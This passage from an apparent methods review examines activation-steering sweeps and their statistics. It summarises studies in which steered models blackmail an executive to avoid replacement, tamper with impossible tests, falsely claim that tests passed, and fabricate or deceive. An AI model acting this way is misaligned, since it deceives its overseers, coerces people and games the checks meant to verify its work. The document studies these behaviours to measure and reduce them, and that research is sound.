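Dropping the incoherent outputs and computing the failure rate among the rest can be misleading, because steering affects which outputs become incoherent. The remaining runs at a high dose may therefore differ from the runs at zero in ways unrelated to honesty. Suppose the agent runs on 100 simple sets of invoices, where it makes false reports 1 percent of the time, and 100 complicated ones, where it does so 11 percent of the time. The overall rate is 6 percent. Now suppose steering makes 90 of the 100 simple runs incoherent and has no other effect. About 11 of the 110 coherent outputs left are false reports, so the measured rate rises to 10 percent even though steering hasn't turned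 any honest report into a false one.

With all three shares, a reader can work out how much the incoherent outputs could affect the false-report rate. If none of the bookkeeping agent's incoherent outputs at α = 8 would otherwise have been false reports, that rate is 31 percent, and if all of them would have been, it is 89 percent. At α = 4 the same limits are 52 and 58 percent. The reader therefore learns the rate fairly precisely at α = 4 but learns almost nothing about it at α = 8.

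Another approach is to discard a whole dose when too many outputs break. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any steering condition in which the model completes fewer than 80 percent of its tasks. This avoids the selection problem because all runs at a dose are kept or discarded together. Researchers have to fix the threshold before they see the failure rates, and they should still report the discarded doses. Luo and colleagues treat fluency as a second response and plot it against concept strength as the coefficient varies, so readers can compare methods at equal fluency.

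### How automatic judges go wrong on broken text

In the Genesis Steering table, 91 percent of responses at a dose of 8 count as compliant and 27 percent as degenerate, so at least 18 percent count as both. At a dose of 12, every response is degenerate, but 26 percent are still labeled compliant. The labels can overlap because they come from separate checks. A response counts as degenerate if it repeats itself or ends in a loop, while another language model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, labels each response as refusal, compliance, off-topic text or gibberish.

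Bodin and colleagues intended the gibberish option to keep broken text out of the compliance rate, but it rarely did. The judge chose it for 0.9 percent of 45,200 responses to harmful requests. A judge instructed to accept partial answers counts a response as compliant when it starts to answer a harmful question and then loops. Bodin and colleagues' flip doses avoid this problem because a degenerate response can't count as a flip.

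Overall checks of a judge may miss such errors. This judge agreed with a separate HarmBench classifier on 94.9 percent of the responses to harmful requests and gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.99. But 88 percent of those responses were refusals, which are easy to recognize, and the agreement figure pools all doses. Judge errors that become more frequent with the dose are especially harmful in a sweep because they create a dose-response curve on their own. If the judge of the bookkeeping agent accepted 26 percent of garbled outputs as false reports, the 58 percent of outputs that are garbled at α = 8 would add 15 points to the failure rate.

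To prevent this, investigators can test outputs for coherence before judging them for the failure, using a check that includes no information about the failure. They can also have people label a random sample of outputs from each dose without knowing the dose, then publish the judge's error rate for each dose. At the highest doses, even a small sample would show whether the judge is scoring coherent reports or fragments.

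### How much of a rate is chance

If n independent runs produce a failure rate p, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At α = 4 the agent failed in 52 percent of 200 runs, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 45 to 59 percent. The formula works poorly when failures are rare. With no failures in 200 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, although a true rate of 1 percent would produce no failures 13 percent of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better in such cases. For the 12 failures in 200 runs at α = 0, it runs from 3.5 to 10.2 percent.

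Both intervals assume that the runs are independent. If the 200 runs consist of 10 repetitions on each of 20 sets of invoices, and repetitions on the same invoices have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The 200 runs then give only as much information as 54 independent runs, and the standard error at α = 4 is 6.8 points. A bootstrap over the sets of invoices accounts for this correlation. The investigators draw 20 sets at random with replacement, recompute the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) resamples the test examples' changes from their unsteered baselines 10,000 times. Comparing each example with its own baseline removes the variation that comes from some examples being harder than others.

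A trend test uses all the doses at once and can find a rise that no two neighboring rows establish. The Cochran–Armitage test asks whether failures are concentrated at the higher doses. If kᵢ of nᵢ runs fail at dose xᵢ, and p̄ is the failure rate over all N runs, the test statistic is

Z = Σ xᵢ(kᵢ − nᵢp̄) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) [ Σ nᵢxᵢ² − (Σ nᵢxᵢ)²/N ] )

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Take only the rows at α = −2, −1, 0 and 1 in the invented table, which have 4, 8, 12 and 18 failures. The numerator is 23, the denominator is 7.05, and Z is 3.3. The step from 6 to 9 percent was about one standard error by itself, but the trend across the four rows is unlikely to be chance. This matters because these small doses are the ones most likely to lie within the natural range. The test looks for a steady rise or fall, so it can miss an inverted U, and the investigators should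 choose the range of doses before they see the results.

Telling two particular doses apart takes more runs than many people expect. The usual target is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent level. The number of runs needed at each dose is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 22 to 32 percent takes 7.85 × 0.389 / 0.01, or about 305 runs per dose. Detecting a rise from 6 to 9 percent takes about 1,200. With the 200 runs per dose in the invented table, the chance of detecting that smaller rise is about one in five. A continuous response, such as the difference between the logits of two answer options, needs fewer runs but measures a preference instead of a failure.

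### Choosing the layer and dose on separate data

A researcher usually tries many layers and strengths before settling on one. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, for example, sweeps the strength at each layer, picks the layer with the widest range of effects, and then adjusts the strength there to widen it further. This is a reasonable way to find a layer, but the effect measured during the search usually overstates the true effect, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.

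Suppose the bookkeeping agent has 32 layers, steering at any of them has no effect, and the investigators run it 200 times per layer. The true failure rate is 6 percent at every layer, but the highest of the 32 measured rates will on average be nearly 10 percent. That rise is at least as large as the real one at α = 1 in the invented table, but if the investigators chose that layer and ran the agent again, it would fail only about 6 percent of the time. They therefore need three separate sets of invoices: one to build the vector, one to choose the layer and the dose, and one for the sweep they report.

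Raj followed this design with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behavior, one set of examples supplied the vector, and a second determined the layer. Raj then chose the coefficient with the largest effect on the behavior that kept the drop in accuracy on three general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 points. The layer and coefficient were fixed before testing on new data. The sizes of the behavioral effects carried over well to the new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The accuracy limits were less reliable, especially the strictest. Of the settings that used any steering, 37.5 percent met the 1-point limit and kept a detectable behavioral effect on new data, compared with 72.7 percent at 3 points and 76.8 percent at 5.

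Some of the failures at the 1-point limit probably reflect small samples. Raj requires the lower confidence bound of the accuracy change to stay within the limit, and the new data had 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark. If steering changed 5 percent of answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the true loss would be zero. With 1,500 questions, the lower bound would still average about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting would fail more often than not.

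Choosing the layer and strength on separate data also makes comparisons between models fairer. Wu and colleagues at first steered every model at the layer two-thirds of the way through, using a steering vector with the same norm as the activation. The share of concepts that showed a specific effect varied erratically between 25 and 88 percent across the five Qwen3 models. They then took a larger set of concepts, chose the layer and strength on some of them, and scored the others. The share was then between 71 and 100 percent. Each model's best layer was about 80 percent of the way through, later than the layer they had picked by hand.

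### A sweep that could not support a causal conclusion

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a failed sweep and explains why it failed. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two variants of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear classifier could tell the two variants' activations apart almost perfectly, but on reworded versions of the questions it scored only 0.52 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier also separated variants fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. The direction it found was nearly perpendicular to the supposed dishonesty direction. This makes differences unrelated to honesty a less worrying explanation for the main result, but doesn't rule them out.

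Zolfaghari then steered the variants trained on correct answers along the dishonesty direction at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 times the mean activation norm, with 60 questions per condition. An automatic score counted a response as incorrect if its text was closer to the wrong reference answer than to the right one. One model has three runs with different random seeds, for seven runs in total.

| Run | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
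|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B, seed 42 | 53% | 43% | 48% | 45% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, seed 123 | 55% | 43% | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B, seed 456 | 70% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 72% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

None of the seven curves rises steadily, and in six of the runs the rates at the two ends of the sweep differ by 5 points or less. With 60 questions per condition and rates near 50 percent, the standard error of each rate is about 6.5 points, and a difference between two rates would have to be about 26 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

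The difference between the ends is 25 points in Llama, about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rate at −1 is almost the same as at 1, although a push away from dishonesty should have made wrong answers rarer. In six of the seven runs, more answers were scored as incorrect at both ends of the sweep than at zero. General damage to the text would produce this pattern whatever the direction represented. Zolfaghari read five outputs per condition and found that many at strengths of 1 and above were single words or short strings repeated dozens of times, most often in Llama. The similarity score is not very informative for such text.

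Zolfaghari rightly draws no conclusion from the sweep about whether the direction influences honesty. With so few questions and so much broken text, the sweep could have produced these curves either way. Zolfaghari proposes testing doses between 0 and 1, which the sweep skipped, and filtering out broken text before scoring. With the norm and spread invented for the bookkeeping agent, one full norm is 50 standard deviations, and the natural range ends below r = 0.1.

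## Sweeps that changed rates of blackmail, cheating and harmful assistance

The strongest published case for a direction behind harmful behavior comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which extracted vectors for 171 emotion concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along some of them changed how often the model blackmailed people and cheated on programming tasks. A vector built from examples of a failure may raise the failure rate only because it carries the words and topics of those examples. That objection doesn't apply here, because the researchers built the vectors from stories about emotions, with no examples of blackmail or cheating.

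### Extracting and cleaning the vectors

The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They recorded the residual stream for each story and averaged it from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = (average activation over stories about e) − (average activation over all the emotions)

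Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common. The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main axes along which its activations varied. They then removed each vector's component along the top axes, using enough of them to explain half of the variance. Their main findings hold without this step, and they acknowledge that some confounds probably remain.

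In a large collection of other documents, each emotion vector's highest projections fell on passages that expressed its emotion. In another test, a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams varied between prompts. As the dose became dangerous, the projection on "afraid" rose and the projection on "calm" fell.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter post about the same study, describes how steering changed harmful behavior. In the blackmail evaluation, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers tested an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released model rarely resorts to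 blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a suite of such scenarios.

Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced especially extreme responses, including one with the line "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Subtracting "nervous" also made blackmail more frequent. The post gives a baseline rate of 22 percent but shows the steered rates only as curves.

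The "angry" vector had a non-monotonic effect on blackmail. Moderate steering increased it, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Exposing the affair replaced blackmail, as degenerate text replaced the harmful answer in the three-outcome example, but exposure is coherent behavior and also harmful. An investigator who counted only blackmail would conclude that strong anger steering made the model safer.

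In the cheating evaluation, the model faces programming tasks whose requirements it can't legitimately meet. One asks for a function that sums a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The tests all use lists with a special mathematical property, so a shortcut can pass them without solving the general problem. Exploiting tests this way is called reward hacking. Adding the "desperate" direction increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it.

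Subtracting the "calm" vector and adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by similar amounts, but the text differed. Subtracting "calm" made the model write outbursts in capital letters and celebrate when the tests passed, while adding "desperate" sometimes produced methodical reasoning with no visible emotion. This is evidence against the explanation that the "desperate" vector only makes the model write emotional text, which then leads it into drastic actions.

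### What the emotion study adds to a sweep

The post uses its steering results to answer whether the "desperate" vector is "actually driving this behavior, or merely correlated with it". These results establish that the vector influences blackmail, but "driving this behavior" also suggests that it was responsible for the blackmail in unsteered runs. That is the use claim, which the steering results don't establish.

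The timing of the "desperate" vector's activity is some evidence that the model uses it. The projection on the vector rose while the model read other people's desperate emails. It spiked when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. In the cheating task, it rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

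However, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing. A sentence about having seven minutes left is urgent, so the projection could rise on it even if the decision didn't depend on the direction. The post describes the spike in a run that ended in blackmail, and investigators would need to know whether the projection rose just as much in the 78 percent of runs that didn't.

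The study's best evidence beyond the sweep comes from the model's preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose one from every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players. Without steering, an activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with the projection of the model's activations on the "blissful" direction as it read about the activity, and at −0.74 with the projection on the "hostile" direction.

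The researchers then selected 35 emotion vectors and added each one while the model read half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5 times the average activation norm. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity evenly matched with another would win 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with each vector's correlation with the ratings without steering.

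The 0.85 correlation between the steering effects and the unsteered correlations is much better evidence of specificity than one rising curve, because strong steering that only disturbed the model in some general way wouldn't produce it. But a correlation ignores scale, so it would still be 0.85 if every steering effect were ten times smaller than the unsteered data predicted. The 35 emotion vectors also aren't independent tests. They vary mainly from unpleasant to pleasant, so a single pleasantness direction that affects preferences could produce much of the agreement. Finally, the test concerns stated preferences, while the evidence on blackmail comes from a handful of vectors.

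Sofroniew and colleagues accurately write that the emotion representations "causally influence" the model's outputs, including its rates of blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. They add that the findings don't imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotion. Steering with "calm" reduced blackmail, but this is only weak evidence that the model uses the "desperate" component, because adding "calm" is a different intervention from removing "desperate".

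### How an emotion vector might change behavior

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used emotion-labeled text to derive two axes in Llama 3.1 8B, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). They then steered the model along the arousal axis and measured how often it refused harmful requests.

| Coefficient | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
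|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 93.5% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 59.5% |

In log-odds, the slope is about 3.4 per unit just below zero and 3.1 just above it, so the response to small doses is nearly symmetrical, as the first-order account predicts. Nine random directions moved the refusal rate by at most 2 or 3 points. The same axis also affected sycophancy. On one set of political questions, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 61 percent of the time at −0.30, 78 percent without steering and 84 percent at +0.30.

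Sun and colleagues attribute the effect on refusals to the model's vocabulary. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different region of the valence-arousal plane from words that open helpful answers, so steering directly changes the probability of the words that begin a refusal, and the rest of the response follows from them. If something similar happens in Claude, the "desperate" vector could increase blackmail partly by making certain words more likely. The vector would still influence blackmail, but the result would be weaker evidence that the model blackmails people because it represents itself as desperate.

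Outside researchers can't rerun the Claude experiments because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines the arrangement of 171 emotion vectors in an open Gemma model but leaves the steering test to future work. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports a pilot with only four prompts, each offering a choice between a shortcut and a proper solution. In a 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 52 to 59 percent, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 45 percent. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the effects reversed, and "calm" raised the probability from 16 to 27 percent.

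### A cheating sweep that measured the natural dose

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the closest open-model counterpart to the reward-hacking experiment, using nearly the same method on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Their "task badness" vector is the average activation on stories about everyday tasks going badly minus the average on stories about everyday tasks going well. None of the stories involves cheating.

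Researchers tested a steering vector on ImpossibleBench, which asks an agent to repair software whose tests contradict each other. The agent can pass only by tampering with the tests or writing code that special-cases them, so an honest agent would report that the task is impossible. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97 percent of unsteered runs. Subtracting the vector at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 times the activation norm reduced this to 83, 39, 10 and 0 percent. On another task with a baseline of 41 percent, adding the vector at 0.125 and 0.25 times the norm raised cheating to 75 and 87 percent.

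The log-odds of cheating fall almost exactly linearly, by 1.9, 2.0 and 1.8 over the first three steps. Extending this line predicts 2 percent cheating at the last step, which is consistent with the observed 0 percent. But at −0.5, the agent repeatedly and falsely claimed in 13 of 20 runs that the test had passed, even directly after a message that it had failed. In runs without cheating, it pointed out the contradictory tests in 99 percent of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, but in only 10 percent at −0.5. An investigator who counted only test tampering would conclude that steering had eliminated the problem, and would miss the new failure that a count of false reports, as with the bookkeeping agent, would reveal.

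At doses up to 0.25 in either direction, the agent always recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, and its general abilities remained largely stable. But steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. It gave up on them sooner with the vector added, while with the vector subtracted, the runs that didn't cheat kept submitting them until they reached the submission limit.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also measured how far the projection moves without steering. In the ten turns before an unsteered agent cheated, it rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activation norm, compared with a rise of 0.2 points in runs without cheating. The larger rise is about a tenth of the +0.25 dose, as they note, and less than a fifth of the smallest positive dose they report. If the log-odds of cheating changed evenly between doses, steering by the same amount would increase cheating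 on the second task from 41 to about 48 percent, and removing the rise would reduce cheating on the first task from 97 to about 96 percent.

The association between a rise in task badness and cheating in unsteered runs seems much stronger than the effect of steering. The rise separates cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77, meaning a randomly chosen cheating run shows a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest run 77 percent of the time. If the rises in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a rise of 2.3 points goes with roughly 3 times the odds of cheating, while steering by the same amount would multiply the odds by 1.3 to 1.4. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of runs. Something that accompanies the rise, such as the record of failed attempts in the transcript, probably accounts for much of the cheating.

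A high projection does not always lead to cheating. In 73 percent of runs without cheating, the projection at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore describe task badness as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, not as a threshold that triggers it. The pattern was different in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where the projection was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

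### Harmful assistance in nine languages

Some sweeps steer along a direction for the model's whole persona. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B. This axis is the model's average activation in its default state minus its average activation while playing other characters. Positive steering pushes the model toward the ordinary assistant, and negative steering pushes it toward role-play. They extracted a separate axis in each of 31 languages. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two extractions in English had a cosine of 0.969.

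The sweep covered nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, with 315 unsafe requests in each. Each request came with a prompt that told the model to play an amoral character. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 3, and only clear and useful help with the harmful request counted as harmful assistance. The steering coefficient was scaled to each language's mean activation norm. The rate of harmful assistance was 51.1 percent without steering, 22.9 percent at +0.75 and 57.7 percent at −0.50.

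The drop of 28 points is more than four times as large as the rise of 7 points. The larger positive dose explains only part of this difference, because the log-odds fell by 1.7 per unit of dose toward the assistant and rose by 0.5 per unit away from it. The baseline was near 50 percent, so the rate had about equal room to move in either direction and a ceiling doesn't explain the difference either.

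One likely reason is that the prompt had already moved the model toward role-play, so a further push had little left to change. Incoherent text may also contribute, because garbled answers can't count as clear and useful help. Any damage from steering would therefore hold down the rise on the negative side and exaggerate the drop on the positive side. Yoo and colleagues had the judge rate how degraded each text was, and those ratings at each dose would show how much of the asymmetry comes from broken output.

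The asymmetry is evidence against the hypothesis that the model gave harmful help because it had drifted away from the assistant persona. If drift were the cause, pushing the model further away should have clearly increased harmful help, but the increase was small. The large drop at +0.75 shows that a strong push toward the assistant can reduce harmful help, but that push was far larger than any drift that occurred. Yoo and colleagues found that when the model gave harmful help without steering, its activations were on average 6 to 8 percent of the activation norm away from the default state. If the log-odds changed linearly with the dose, a correction of that size would reduce the rate only from 51 to about 48 percent.

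Averaged over the negative doses, steering with a language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful assistance than steering with the English axis. That difference is small in absolute terms but substantial compared with a total rise of 7 points.

### Deception in Llama 3.1 70B

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran a sweep on a failure much like the bookkeeping agent's. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a missing guard led to an injury, and reporting it would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether the guard failure caused an injury. Luikham calls deception in such cases spontaneous because nobody tells the model to deceive. In the other setting, the model is told to deceive.

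Luikham computed difference-in-means vectors from both settings, scaled them to length 1, and added them at layers 19 to 32 on every token. A judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false). The table gives average scores on the spontaneous scenarios. The vectors in the first two rows come from activations at the last token of the prompt, and those in the third row come from activations in the response.

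| Steering vector | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, from prompt | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 61.4 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| Spontaneous, from prompt | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 36.2 | 45.9 | 29.0 |
| Spontaneous, from response | 35.8 | 20.4 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 28.5 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Six random directions (range) | 3.1–11.8 | 4.1–10.5 | 4.5–7.0 | – | 4.2–7.1 | 3.9–7.3 | 3.4–7.4 |

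The first two vectors both raise fabrication far more than any random direction does. But the instructed and spontaneous directions taken from the prompt are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.05 at layer 35, slightly above the steered layers. This is a real case of the sixteen investigators' problem.

A classifier trained at the last token of the prompt predicted which spontaneous scenarios would lead to deception with 53 percent accuracy, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, compared with 93 percent in the response. But vectors from the last prompt token steered better than vectors from the response. A direction can therefore have a large effect on deception even when unsteered activations at that token barely predict whether the model will deceive.

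The third row rises at both ends. Subtracting the response-based vector at −1 raised fabrication to 20.4, although the judge still rated coherence at 99 out of 100. At −1.5, coherence fell to 80. The scores at ±1.5 are much less reliable than the others, because the judge agreed less with a human rater there. Luikham compared the two on 120 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.73 without steering and at moderate strengths, but only 0.39 at ±1.5. The judge was also more lenient about the coherence of degraded text, giving it an average of 50 where the human gave 24.

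### Comparing the studies

The table gives the main sweep from each study. The coefficients mean different things in different rows.

| Study and model | Direction | Reported doses | Unsteered | Steered | Comparison directions | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Desperate" and "calm" | Fractions of the mean activation norm | 22% blackmail | Higher with "desperate", lower with "calm" | Other emotions | No figure stated |
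| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Task badness | −0.5 to +0.25 of the norm | 97% and 41% cheating on two tasks | 0% at −0.5 on the first; 87% at +0.25 on the second | Desperation, task impossibility | Largely stable to ±0.25, impaired at −0.5 |
| Yoo and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Assistant axis | −0.50 to +0.75, scaled to each language's norm | 51.1% harmful assistance | 57.7% at −0.50; 22.9% at +0.75 | English axis, one random direction | Judged, no figure stated |
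| Luikham, Llama 3.1 70B | Instructed deception, from prompt | −1.5 to +1.5, unit vector at 14 layers | Fabrication score 6.2 | 1.3 at −1; 84.8 at +1 | Six random directions | 100 at −1; 97 at +1 |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Arousal | −0.45 to +0.45, unit vector at every layer | 86.5% refusal | 93.5% at −0.30; 59.5% at +0.30 | Nine random directions | Under 2% abnormal up to ±0.20; 29–71% at ±0.45 |

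The doses used by Luikham and by Sun and colleagues can't be judged large or small from their coefficients, because both studies add a unit vector at many layers and neither states its coefficient relative to the activation norm. Sun and colleagues needed coefficients about seven times as large to produce comparable shifts in two Qwen3 models. Only the two Qwen studies in the table, on cheating and on harmful assistance, allow a direct comparison between the steering dose and the displacement that occurs without steering. In both, the dose is several times larger than that displacement.

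Some sweeps don't change behavior as intended. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a deception sweep at seven coefficients from −2 to 2, measured by an internal readout and a judge's score. On a set of role-playing prompts, the internal readout for one direction rose steadily as the coefficient increased from −0.5 to 2. Judged deception was 6.71 at both 0 and 2, and it was highest, at 7.96, at −2, where the vector should have reduced it. The sweep would have looked successful if it had been evaluated only by the internal readout.

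*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports lie rates in six scenarios under steering along a reward-hacking direction, with 20 runs per scenario at each coefficient. When the coefficient went from 0 to −16, the lie rate fell in four scenarios and rose in the other two, including from 70 to 90 percent in one about a résumé. Across all six, it fell from 33 to 27 percent, a drop of only about one standard error.

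## Random directions and other comparison tests

Several of the sweeps described so far included random vectors because a hard enough push in any direction might change a model's behavior, and general damage can be mistaken for the effect of a particular direction. The bookkeeping agent, for example, has to get many steps right to discover that the accounts don't balance, but it can falsely report that they do in one careless sentence. Disturbing its reasoning in almost any way could therefore produce more false reports. The same disturbance would probably make blackmail rarer, because blackmail takes planning.

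To test whether a steering effect depends on the candidate vector's direction, investigators scale another vector to the same length and add it at the same layer and tokens, with the same coefficients. If the failure rate changes as much as it did with the candidate, the effect doesn't depend on the candidate's direction. How much the test rules out depends on which comparison vector they choose.

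### Random directions

An investigator draws a random direction by sampling each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector. The squared cosines between a vector and a full set of perpendicular axes sum to 1, so in 4,096 dimensions they average 1/4,096. A random direction's typical cosine to any given direction is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose the concealment vector's cosine with the effective direction is 0.25. A random vector of the same length then typically has about a sixteenth of the concealment vector's slope. At α = 4, the concealment vector raises false reports from 6 percent to 52 percent, while a random vector would typically move them to 5 or 7 percent. Only about one random direction in 700 has a cosine with the effective direction above 0.05 or below −0.05.

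Random directions are a weak comparison that almost any vector built from the agent's failures will beat. Beating them rules out general disruption but little else. A harder test, which takes no extra work, draws the random directions from the 60 or so dimensions along which Llama's activations mostly vary, by Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate. Such directions would have a typical cosine of 0.13 to any direction within those dimensions, eight times the usual figure.

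The number of random directions also matters. If investigators try N of them and k change the failure rate at least as much as the candidate does, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With four random directions, p can't fall below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. The formula uses only how the directions' scores rank, not how far apart they are. With Luikham's six random directions, the p-value can't fall below 0.14, although at a coefficient of +1 the instructed-deception vector's fabrication score was more than ten times as high as any random direction's.

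Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, compared a steering direction for a harmless behavior with 48 random directions. Some chat models offer feedback to users who share something they made and only want it acknowledged. Kwon trained a linear classifier to tell these users' messages from those of users who wanted criticism, then steered along the classifier's direction. On 24 test messages, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave feedback 17 times when steered toward criticism and 3 times when steered toward acknowledgment, a gap of 14. A 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of 16. The largest gaps from random directions were 13 and 15, respectively, so p is 1/49, or about 0.02, for both models.

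The learned direction came out ahead by one reply in each comparison. The gaps for random directions were centered near zero, but the largest were far bigger than expected from cosines near 0.02. At these doses, steering along some random directions probably changed the replies by disrupting the model.

Kwon also reports a direction that failed the comparison with random directions. It separated users who wanted support with a difficulty from users who wanted a solution, and steering toward support made unwanted solutions rarer. But the learned direction's gaps in two models were 6 and 11, while random directions reached 19 and 16, so Kwon reports a null result. Without the comparison, the sweep would have looked like a success.

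### Shuffled labels and unrelated concepts

To build a shuffled-label vector, the investigators randomly assign the labels "failing" and "normal" to the same recorded runs that produced the candidate, then compute a vector by the same method. The two groups differ only by chance, but the vector still lies among the directions in which bookkeeping runs vary. The investigators must lengthen it to match the candidate's length, because a chance difference between two averages shrinks as the number of runs grows.

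The shuffled-label comparison rules out the possibility that the recipe would produce an effective vector from any split of the data, but it doesn't catch confounds. If the failing runs happened to involve longer invoices, the real vector would partly represent invoice length, and shuffling would remove that along with everything else that distinguishes the groups. In Kwon's experiment, shuffled-label vectors reached gaps of at most 10 and 9, against 14 and 16 for the learned direction. But in an earlier run one shuffled vector tied with the learned one, and Kwon doesn't rest the specificity claim on this test.

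Vectors for unrelated concepts are usually the strictest comparison, because they represent something the model distinguishes and the later layers are therefore more likely to respond to them than to a random vector. For the bookkeeping agent, investigators could use vectors for formality, haste or a different kind of mistake. If the haste vector increases false reports as much as the supposed concealment vector does, they have little reason to call the second one a concealment vector.

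*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows the value of this test most clearly. The researchers studied function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. The tasks were harmless ones in which Llama translated English words into Spanish and Qwen put verbs into the past tense. The researchers scrambled the answers to the ten worked examples in each prompt so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then added the function vector at one layer to see whether it restored the right answer.

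Each vector's score is based on how much it increased the model's preference for the right answer on 64 new prompts. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the same average improvement as copying in the activations from an unscrambled prompt at that layer and every later one.

In Llama, the function vector scored 0.824, and four other vectors of equal length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the function vector scored 0.544 and a random vector 0.175, but three structured vectors scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. If the researchers had tried only the random vector, the function vector would have looked specific in both models, since even in Qwen it scored about three times as high as the random vector.

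Two of the three structured vectors are differences between activations on correct and scrambled prompts from the same task, so their success does not count against the past-tense function vector. The third is a function vector for a different task, and it also scored higher than the past-tense one. The Qwen vector's effect at this strength is therefore not specific to the past tense.

### Reversing the sign

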